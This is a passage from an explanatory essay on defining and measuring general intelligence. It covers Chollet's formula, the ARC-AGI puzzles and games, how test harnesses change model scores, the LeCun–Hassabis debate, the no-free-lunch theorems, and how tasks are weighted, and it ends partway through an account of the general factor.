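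Here *T* runs over the tasks in a chosen scope, θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the required skill level, and ω<sub>*T*</sub> weights each task by how much it matters. *C* runs over the courses of practice that bring the learner to that level, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is the probability of each.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the exact value, which depends on the choice of reference machine. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should keep priors and experience as equal as they can and set tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

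### Adaptation with limited resources

Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Pei Wang has argued for a related definition, that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An intelligent system has finite processing power and must handle problems as they arrive, meet their deadlines, and accept tasks its designers never foresaw. AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, isn't intelligent in this sense because it needs unlimited computation. A pocket calculator isn't either, because it applies a fixed method that is always sufficient. Wang's definition accounts for time and computing power, which Chollet's formula leaves out, but it describes how a system works and doesn't provide a score.

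In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett compares several definitions and also settles on adaptation. He describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Scientists have to choose what to investigate, design experiments and infer causes from the results, all with limited resources. Bennett thinks the main obstacles for current systems are how much data and energy they need.

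Bennett's standard is a human profession, and Chollet's definition also refers to humans. Someone has to choose the scope of tasks, and Chollet chose the human one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

The choice of priors also introduces a human standard. Chollet wants tests to require only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding that people have from infancy. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. Limiting tests to this knowledge makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, but a machine built around other assumptions, for example about radio signals,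 could do badly on such a test and still be an excellent learner. Wang's definition avoids the human standard but provides no way to rank two systems.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

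In one of the public puzzles, the first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that the areas enclosed by the green lines have turned yellow. The examples also contain open curves, and the space beside them stays black, so the rule can't be to fill any space next to a green line. The puzzle requires the idea of inside and outside, but no language or school knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

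Language models did poorly on the puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. Chollet nevertheless thought o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had not.

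ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take more steps to work out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that people need about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 for one from the first set. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), records that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24% of the puzzles, using a small model at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

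The foundation itself doubts that these scores measure only what Chollet intended. Anyone can have a model invent and solve new grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, the model will have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in the test. The foundation believes this happened with both sets, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

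In the formula, such training raises *P* and lowers *GD*. The number of correct answers goes up, but intelligence, as Chollet defines it, may increase much less.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded by replacing puzzles with games. It launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones are harder because they combine what the player learned earlier.

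In one public game, code-named cd82, one key rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and there is a pattern in the top left corner. The player has to discover that the goal is to reproduce the pattern, and that the direction of the bucket determines where the paint goes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed at it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth move that a key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another key applied paint, but never combined these facts into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation and for the colour-filling game Flood-It.

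The designers tried to make preparation useless. They avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

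### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore about the group as a whole, and the selection rule guarantees that it is true.

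Individuals did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, as did eight of the 11 who tried cd82, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how few actions they need, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>. With a baseline of 10 actions, a machine that needs 100 scores 1%, rather than the 10% it would get without the square. A machine that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 12 scores 69%.

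Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

Official tests are slightly harsher than the formula. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. The machine that needed 100 actions would be stopped at 50 and score zero.

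The foundation also revised the human baseline, which was originally the second-best player's action count on each level. That made luck too important, because on at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 actions. The old baseline would be 10 and the new one is 12, so a machine that takes 12 now scores 100%, up from 69%. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level wouldn't pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

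Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on that level, so a score of 100% means matching the typical successful player on every level of every game. The average person does far worse than that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

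### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In early July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The harness is the minimal software that the foundation uses for every company's model, while the adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. Later models show similar gaps. The figures below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

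| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's running table doesn't name the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, but the adapter is the likely one, since the standard score is 81.2%.)

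Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

In one run with the adapter, which scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had instead predicted that machines might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. It now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

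The games are much harder for most models than the static grid puzzles. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and models from DeepSeek and Meta show a similar gap. The results alone don't show whether the games require abilities that the grid puzzles don't, or whether training on grid puzzles inflated the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

### Astra's notation

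The standard harness lets a model carry notes from one turn to the next, and Astra's notes were unusually compact. Astra developed an algebraic shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In a game called s5i5, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note paired each operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, and that it was carrying nothing and facing west.

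ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things less precisely. The notes are good evidence that Astra was tracking how a game worked. Opus 4.7 had noticed what individual keys did in cd82, while Astra connected such facts to a plan in its notes.

When the foundation's testers also let Astra write and run programs, it built small sets of tools for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on screen. The human players had no such help, and the foundation attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

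### Why the harness matters so much

Because a model's weights stay fixed during a game, it remembers only what the harness puts into its input.

OpenAI became suspicious in July, when Sol did badly on simple-looking games even though it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Sol reasons privately before each move, and the standard harness deleted this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also removed the oldest material once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids. Some levels take a person around 50 moves, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end.

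OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol's private reasoning was kept and older material was summarised by the model (compaction) rather than deleted. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later showed a large effect too.

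Those tests also give some hint of which setting matters. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, of which these are four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter, but with the standard harness Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This is probably because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% when there was presumably no private reasoning to preserve. If so, deleted reasoning only partly explains the standard harness's lower scores, and much of the adapter's gain came from better handling of the long record of the game.

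Some of the failures that ARC Prize found in earlier models may have the same cause. In its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize reported that models could win a level without learning the game, which could easily happen to a player that forgets its reasoning after every move. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because in one game Opus won the first level with a wrong theory of what a click did, then kept using the theory after it stopped working.

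### Which score is the right one?

The foundation originally had a good argument against elaborate harnesses. A designer who knows the games can put strategies into the software, so the score partly measures the designer's intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search the record of its past moves by writing code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but remained at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games.

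OpenAI's settings are different, because developers use them for all kinds of work and they contain no information about the games. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

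In the foundation's view, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, with each model choosing what to write down, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory system its developer designed for it. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra fell well short of that.

The adapter score seems fairer, however, for comparing models with people. Human players kept their memories between moves. A person who had to start each turn with only written notes would probably do much worse, and few would conclude that the person was bad at learning. But the adapter score describes a model together with its memory system. That is reasonable for judging what an artificial system can do, since Chollet's definition applies to whole systems. It is less useful for ranking models, whose order can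 depend on the harness. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 by 11 points on the standard harness but loses to it with the adapters.

### What the games leave uncounted

Both scores count only experience within the game, while Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge a player starts with. Suppose two players each receive 300 bits of useful information during a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, but one starts with 100 relevant bits out of 1,000 and the other with 600. If they take the same number of actions, they get the same ARC score, but the formula gives the first player an intelligence of 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the second 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67.

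The foundation tries to solve this by making the games so new that only core knowledge helps. It can keep its games private and check that they differ from each other, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a company could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format. Nothing the foundation has published shows that OpenAI did this with Astra. Human players also bring a great deal of experience, and many have played video games for years.

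Researchers who care about efficiency in Chollet's sense sometimes build systems that look weak on a leaderboard. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that started with random weights, trained for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles and no other data, and solved 44% of the public test puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. The program needs very little experience, but it relies on pattern-matchers that Case and Danger wrote by hand, which count as priors. By Chollet's formula, Vakde's network might compare well with a model that scores twice as high after training on much of the internet, but nobody has a way to do the calculation.

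The action count also excludes reasoning steps, and the game waits while the player considers a move, so a machine can compute for as long as its budget allows. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. This difference would matter under Wang's definition, which makes limited time and resources part of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected to universal intelligence on similar grounds.

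### The contest results of December 2026

The foundation also runs a yearly contest with different rules. According to ARC Prize, entrants must publish their code, and their programs run without internet access, so the programs can't use models such as Astra or Claude. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the organisers promised to continue the contest until an efficient open-source entry scored 85%.

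Four teams passed that mark on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of December 4, 2026. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

The entries show that careful engineering can greatly improve an open model's results. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games on the contest's public leaderboards. For the games, it ran a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agents tested guesses about a game with short series of moves. They saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files, which they could still consult when earlier material no longer fitted into the model's input. Frieder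 attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

Alexis Fox and colleagues, who built the Duke harness, won first place in the contest for papers with a system that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. They were working on the same memory problem that OpenAI had found in the standard harness. By the foundation's own reasoning, these scores partly measure the skill of the people who designed systems for this test, so they are weaker evidence of general intelligence than an equal score from a model that nobody had prepared for it.

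### Why a perfect score doesn't settle the matter

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, while problems outside them are often open-ended.

This follows from the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under that definition, one skill that people pick up easily and a machine can't is enough to show that the machine lacks AGI. Success on 135 games, or on any other finite set, can only make AGI more plausible. How much more depends on how well the games represent human skills, and they include no conversation, physical work or projects that last for months.

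Critics could reply that the foundation will always be able to switch to a harder test. When it published its human data, it wrote that AGI had not arrived and called the data "the receipt". Once machines had overtaken the human baseline, it began to look for a harder test. But in December 2024 Chollet had proposed a stopping point, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Machines could meet this standard, although it is demanding.

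The next version may not meet that standard. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people could do them without training. If most people also find the new tasks hard, a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks something people have.

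## Is any intelligence fully general?

The ARC tests use people as the model of a general learner. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only imagine they are general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

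In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that no completely general intelligence can exist. He bases this on the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in 1996, for programs that learn from labelled examples. He and William Macready published a version for search in 1997.

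*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the learning version with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright, and whether it smells. These three yes-or-no features give 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 kinds of bowl. Suppose they have tried six kinds and disliked them all. That leaves four possibilities for how the other two kinds taste. The table gives the share of wrong guesses that three learners would make in each case.

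| Learner's guess about the two new bowls | Neither is tasty | Only the second is | Only the first is | Both are tasty | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty (more of the same) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Both are tasty (a reversal) | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Only the second is tasty | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The remaining guess, that only the first is tasty, also averages ½. Every learner, however sophisticated, must make one of these four guesses, so all learners tie. The same reasoning works whatever the first six bowls tasted like, so the tie holds across all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

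Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states the general result. For any training set *d* and any two learners *A* and *B*,

E(Φ | *d*, *A*) = E(Φ | *d*, *B*),

where Φ is the error on cases outside the training set, and the average treats every possible rule linking cases to labels as equally likely. Cases inside the training set don't count, because a learner could get those right by memorising them. The theorem covers a simple count of right and wrong answers, but not every way of scoring errors.

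In a search problem, an unknown function *f* gives a value to each point in a finite set, such as the height of each square on a map, and an algorithm chooses which squares to look at. After it has looked at *m* different squares, a measure Φ rates what it found, for instance by the lowest height. Wolpert and Macready proved that, for any two algorithms,

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*),

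where the sum runs over every possible function. Over all possible maps, an algorithm that always heads uphill is as good at finding low ground as one that always heads downhill.

The learning theorem also applies to cross-validation, a common practice in which researchers test several methods on data held back from training and keep the one that does best. Averaged over every possible problem, keeping the one that does worst would work just as well.

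### The case that people are specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue that people are specialists who can't see their own limits. They say the skills that make an educated adult's abilities seem wide-ranging, such as planning, walking, handling small objects and thinking abstractly, are the ones human ancestors needed to survive. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers while chess is easy. Walking feels easy to people because it was essential to survival.

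People can also be called general because they can train for almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. LeCun told Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat a person at chess. Some animals also have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echoes. Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

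The chess example shows that people reach only a modest level at chess. It doesn't show that they are narrow, since the program that beats Carlsen is far narrower than he is.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. The argument assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but say it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

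### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal. They require a definition to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they argue that the well-known ones fail. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, and Chollet's inconsistent, because he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter unmeasurable, because it would require testing an ever-growing list of tasks. The objection to Legg and Hutter is weak, since their formula is a scale and can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

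Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect the best results to come from specialised systems, and their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that greatly improved the prediction of protein structures by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry could match AlphaFold, but they allow that a broad system might if it contained specialised parts. This makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any successful generalist as a collection of specialists.

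Although its name omits the word "general", superhuman adaptable intelligence requires a very wide range of ability. Most people would say a system is generally intelligent if it could learn to beat humans at everything humans do. LeCun's disagreement with them is partly about vocabulary. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

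The definition includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined utility or specified how to decide which tasks matter. Until someone does, nobody can say whether a system that learns chemistry in a day and carpentry in a year is more adaptable than one that does the reverse.

### A structured world

The tie in the oatmeal example depends on treating all four possibilities as equally likely. Under that assumption, a run of bad bowls, whether six or six million, is no evidence about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote early critics of the theorems who described this as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

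Suppose instead that bowls of oatmeal tend to resemble each other, so that "neither is tasty" has a probability of 0.7 and the other three possibilities have 0.1 each. The average error is now 0.2 for the learner who expects more of the same, 0.8 for the learner who expects a reversal, and 0.5 for the third.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that when all functions in a finite set are equally likely, search algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set gives another function in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps would put summits next to valley floors all over the map, unlike any real terrain. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people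 care about in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

Wolpert agrees that the theorems are no reason to believe in a uniform distribution, but he warns that rejecting it doesn't show which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected performance is its average result over all problems, weighted by each problem's probability. If "both are tasty" had a probability of 0.7, the learner who expects a reversal would win by 0.2 to 0.8. Wolpert also proves that search algorithms tie again if one averages over every way of assigning the probabilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average just treats all the assignments as equally likely instead, and that Wolpert has to justify that assumption.

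Sterkenburg and Grünwald think nobody needs to prove that the whole universe is regular. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which is the user's assumption about what kind of pattern to look for. Researchers can show that an algorithm does as well as possible given the model, and users can defend that model for their particular task.

A weaker theorem holds without the uniform average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and some other learner does well. LeCun is therefore right that no learner is completely general. But the theorem applies to every learner, so it can't show that people in particular are narrow.

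### Can a brain learn anything computable?

Hassabis conceded on X that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers a system general if its architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described brains and large AI models as approximate versions of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

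This argument leaves out the difference between computing and learning. A universal Turing machine can run any program someone gives it, while a learner has to find the right program from examples. No computable learner can do that for every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, another program can run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. The resulting string is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A learner that had assumed this string from the start would get every digit right.

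Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe related theorems that Gordon Belot collected. Under several standards of success, for every computable predictor there is another predictor that succeeds in all the same situations and in some others, so no computable predictor is the best.

Hassabis could answer that a person can be told the rule, and that instructions are a kind of data. But a laptop with enough memory can also follow any program it receives, so this kind of universality doesn't distinguish people from laptops.

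Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A calculation supports them. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, so there are 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup> rules for sorting them into two groups. A brain or computer with 10<sup>15</sup> bits of memory has at most 2<sup>10<sup>15</sup></sup> possible states, so it can represent only a tiny share of the rules. However, almost all of these rules are patternless lists of about 10<sup>30</sup> answers, which nobody has any use for. The count also isn't much help in comparing a person with a thermostat, because both can handle practically none of the rules.

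Hassabis has a better argument, which is that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering yet produced chess, modern science and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to do, but that range must be very wide if it includes designing airliners.

Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many people in AI and neuroscience answer LeCun by treating generality as a matter of degree. People are generalists compared with a calculator, even though they aren't the best at every task. This view is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. One system is clearly more general than another if it does well at everything the other does well at, and at other things too. A person and a bat can't be ranked this way because each can do things the other can't, so ranking them requires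 deciding how much each ability counts.

Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair, also asks for more than breadth. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis requires AGI to have the full cognitive range of the human brain and to think originally. In February 2026 he proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system that has only the science known before 1901 must work out Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity, without hints. Almost no human could pass, so the test measures exceptional ability in physics more than range.

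### Realists and pluralists

Anyone who adds up different abilities assumes that they belong on a common scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers disagree about this, often without saying so. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that science can discover, and that researchers can rank systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no scale covers them all. Many researchers hold views in between.

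| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Results in many domains, combined into one score | Results in each domain separately, with no total |
| Comparing two systems | One can be more intelligent than the other | A single ranking makes no sense |
| Larger models score higher | Progress towards general intelligence | A better fit to particular benchmarks |
| A model fails at something | An engineering problem | A sign that it works in a different way |

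Universal intelligence is a realist measure, and Oldenburg and colleagues also class the ARC tests as realist. A pluralist would prefer separate tests, such as ConceptARC for abstract concepts and FANToM for understanding what other people know and believe.

Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist says that ants and forest animals solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that this common problem exists only in the observer's description. But an engineer could compare the methods by building robots that use each one, releasing them in both places, and counting how many get home. The desert and the forest would probably produce opposite rankings.

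Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If researchers judge every creature only in its own setting, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. They suggest that properties such as efficiency, inventiveness and danger to others then become more useful to study.

LeCun doesn't fit neatly into either group. He thinks intelligence consists of predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which sounds realist, but he also thinks every intelligence is specialised. Someone could also believe in a single underlying capacity and still test each domain separately, because nobody has a trustworthy overall measure. Psychologists similarly dispute whether *g* is a real capacity or only a statistical summary.

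### Are the weights arbitrary?

Ranking two systems requires weighting the tasks, unless one system is at least as good as the other at everything. Even a plain average weights every task equally. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, and in Chollet's, someone has to set them directly.

The choice of criteria for success can completely change the result. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that humans look like the most successful species if success means technology. If it means lasting a long time, horseshoe crabs are far ahead, having existed for over 450 million years, compared with about 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*. Klotz regards intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in particular situations, and says that choosing the criteria always involves values.

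Weights can be well founded even when they depend on value judgments. Suppose a hospital that examines 900 patients with fractures and 100 with tumours each month is choosing between two programs for reading scans.

| | Fractures found | Tumours found | Total missed | Total if a missed tumour counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 855 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 85 | 445 |
| Program Q | 810 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 105 | 240 |

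P misses fewer problems, but Q is better if a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a missed fracture. The hospital can look up how many patients of each kind it has. The factor of ten is a value judgement, but doctors can defend it, and anyone who wants patients to survive has reason to accept a similar figure. The ranking therefore depends on the hospital's purpose, but it is not arbitrary.

General intelligence is harder to rank because it must serve many purposes, including some that nobody has thought of yet. People can still agree on some rankings without agreeing on the weights. In the oatmeal example, the learner who expects more of the same beats the learner who expects a reversal whenever "neither is tasty" is more probable than "both are tasty", whatever the exact probabilities. Similarly, a person ranks above a pocket calculator unless arithmetic gets nearly all the weight. The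 ranking of a person against a language model is much less stable and could depend on how much weight physical work gets.

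## Do benchmark scores reveal one general ability?

The choice of weights matters less if abilities are correlated. If the system that is better at law is nearly always better at chemistry and programming too, almost any weighting ranks the systems in the same order. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, and language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated even more strongly. Researchers disagree about why.

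### How a general factor comes out of test scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
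| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

Psychologists call a table with only positive correlations a positive manifold. To summarise it, they can use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The analyst first rescales each test's scores so that their variance, a measure of spread, is 1, so the four variances add up to 4. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance of the weighted total without limit.

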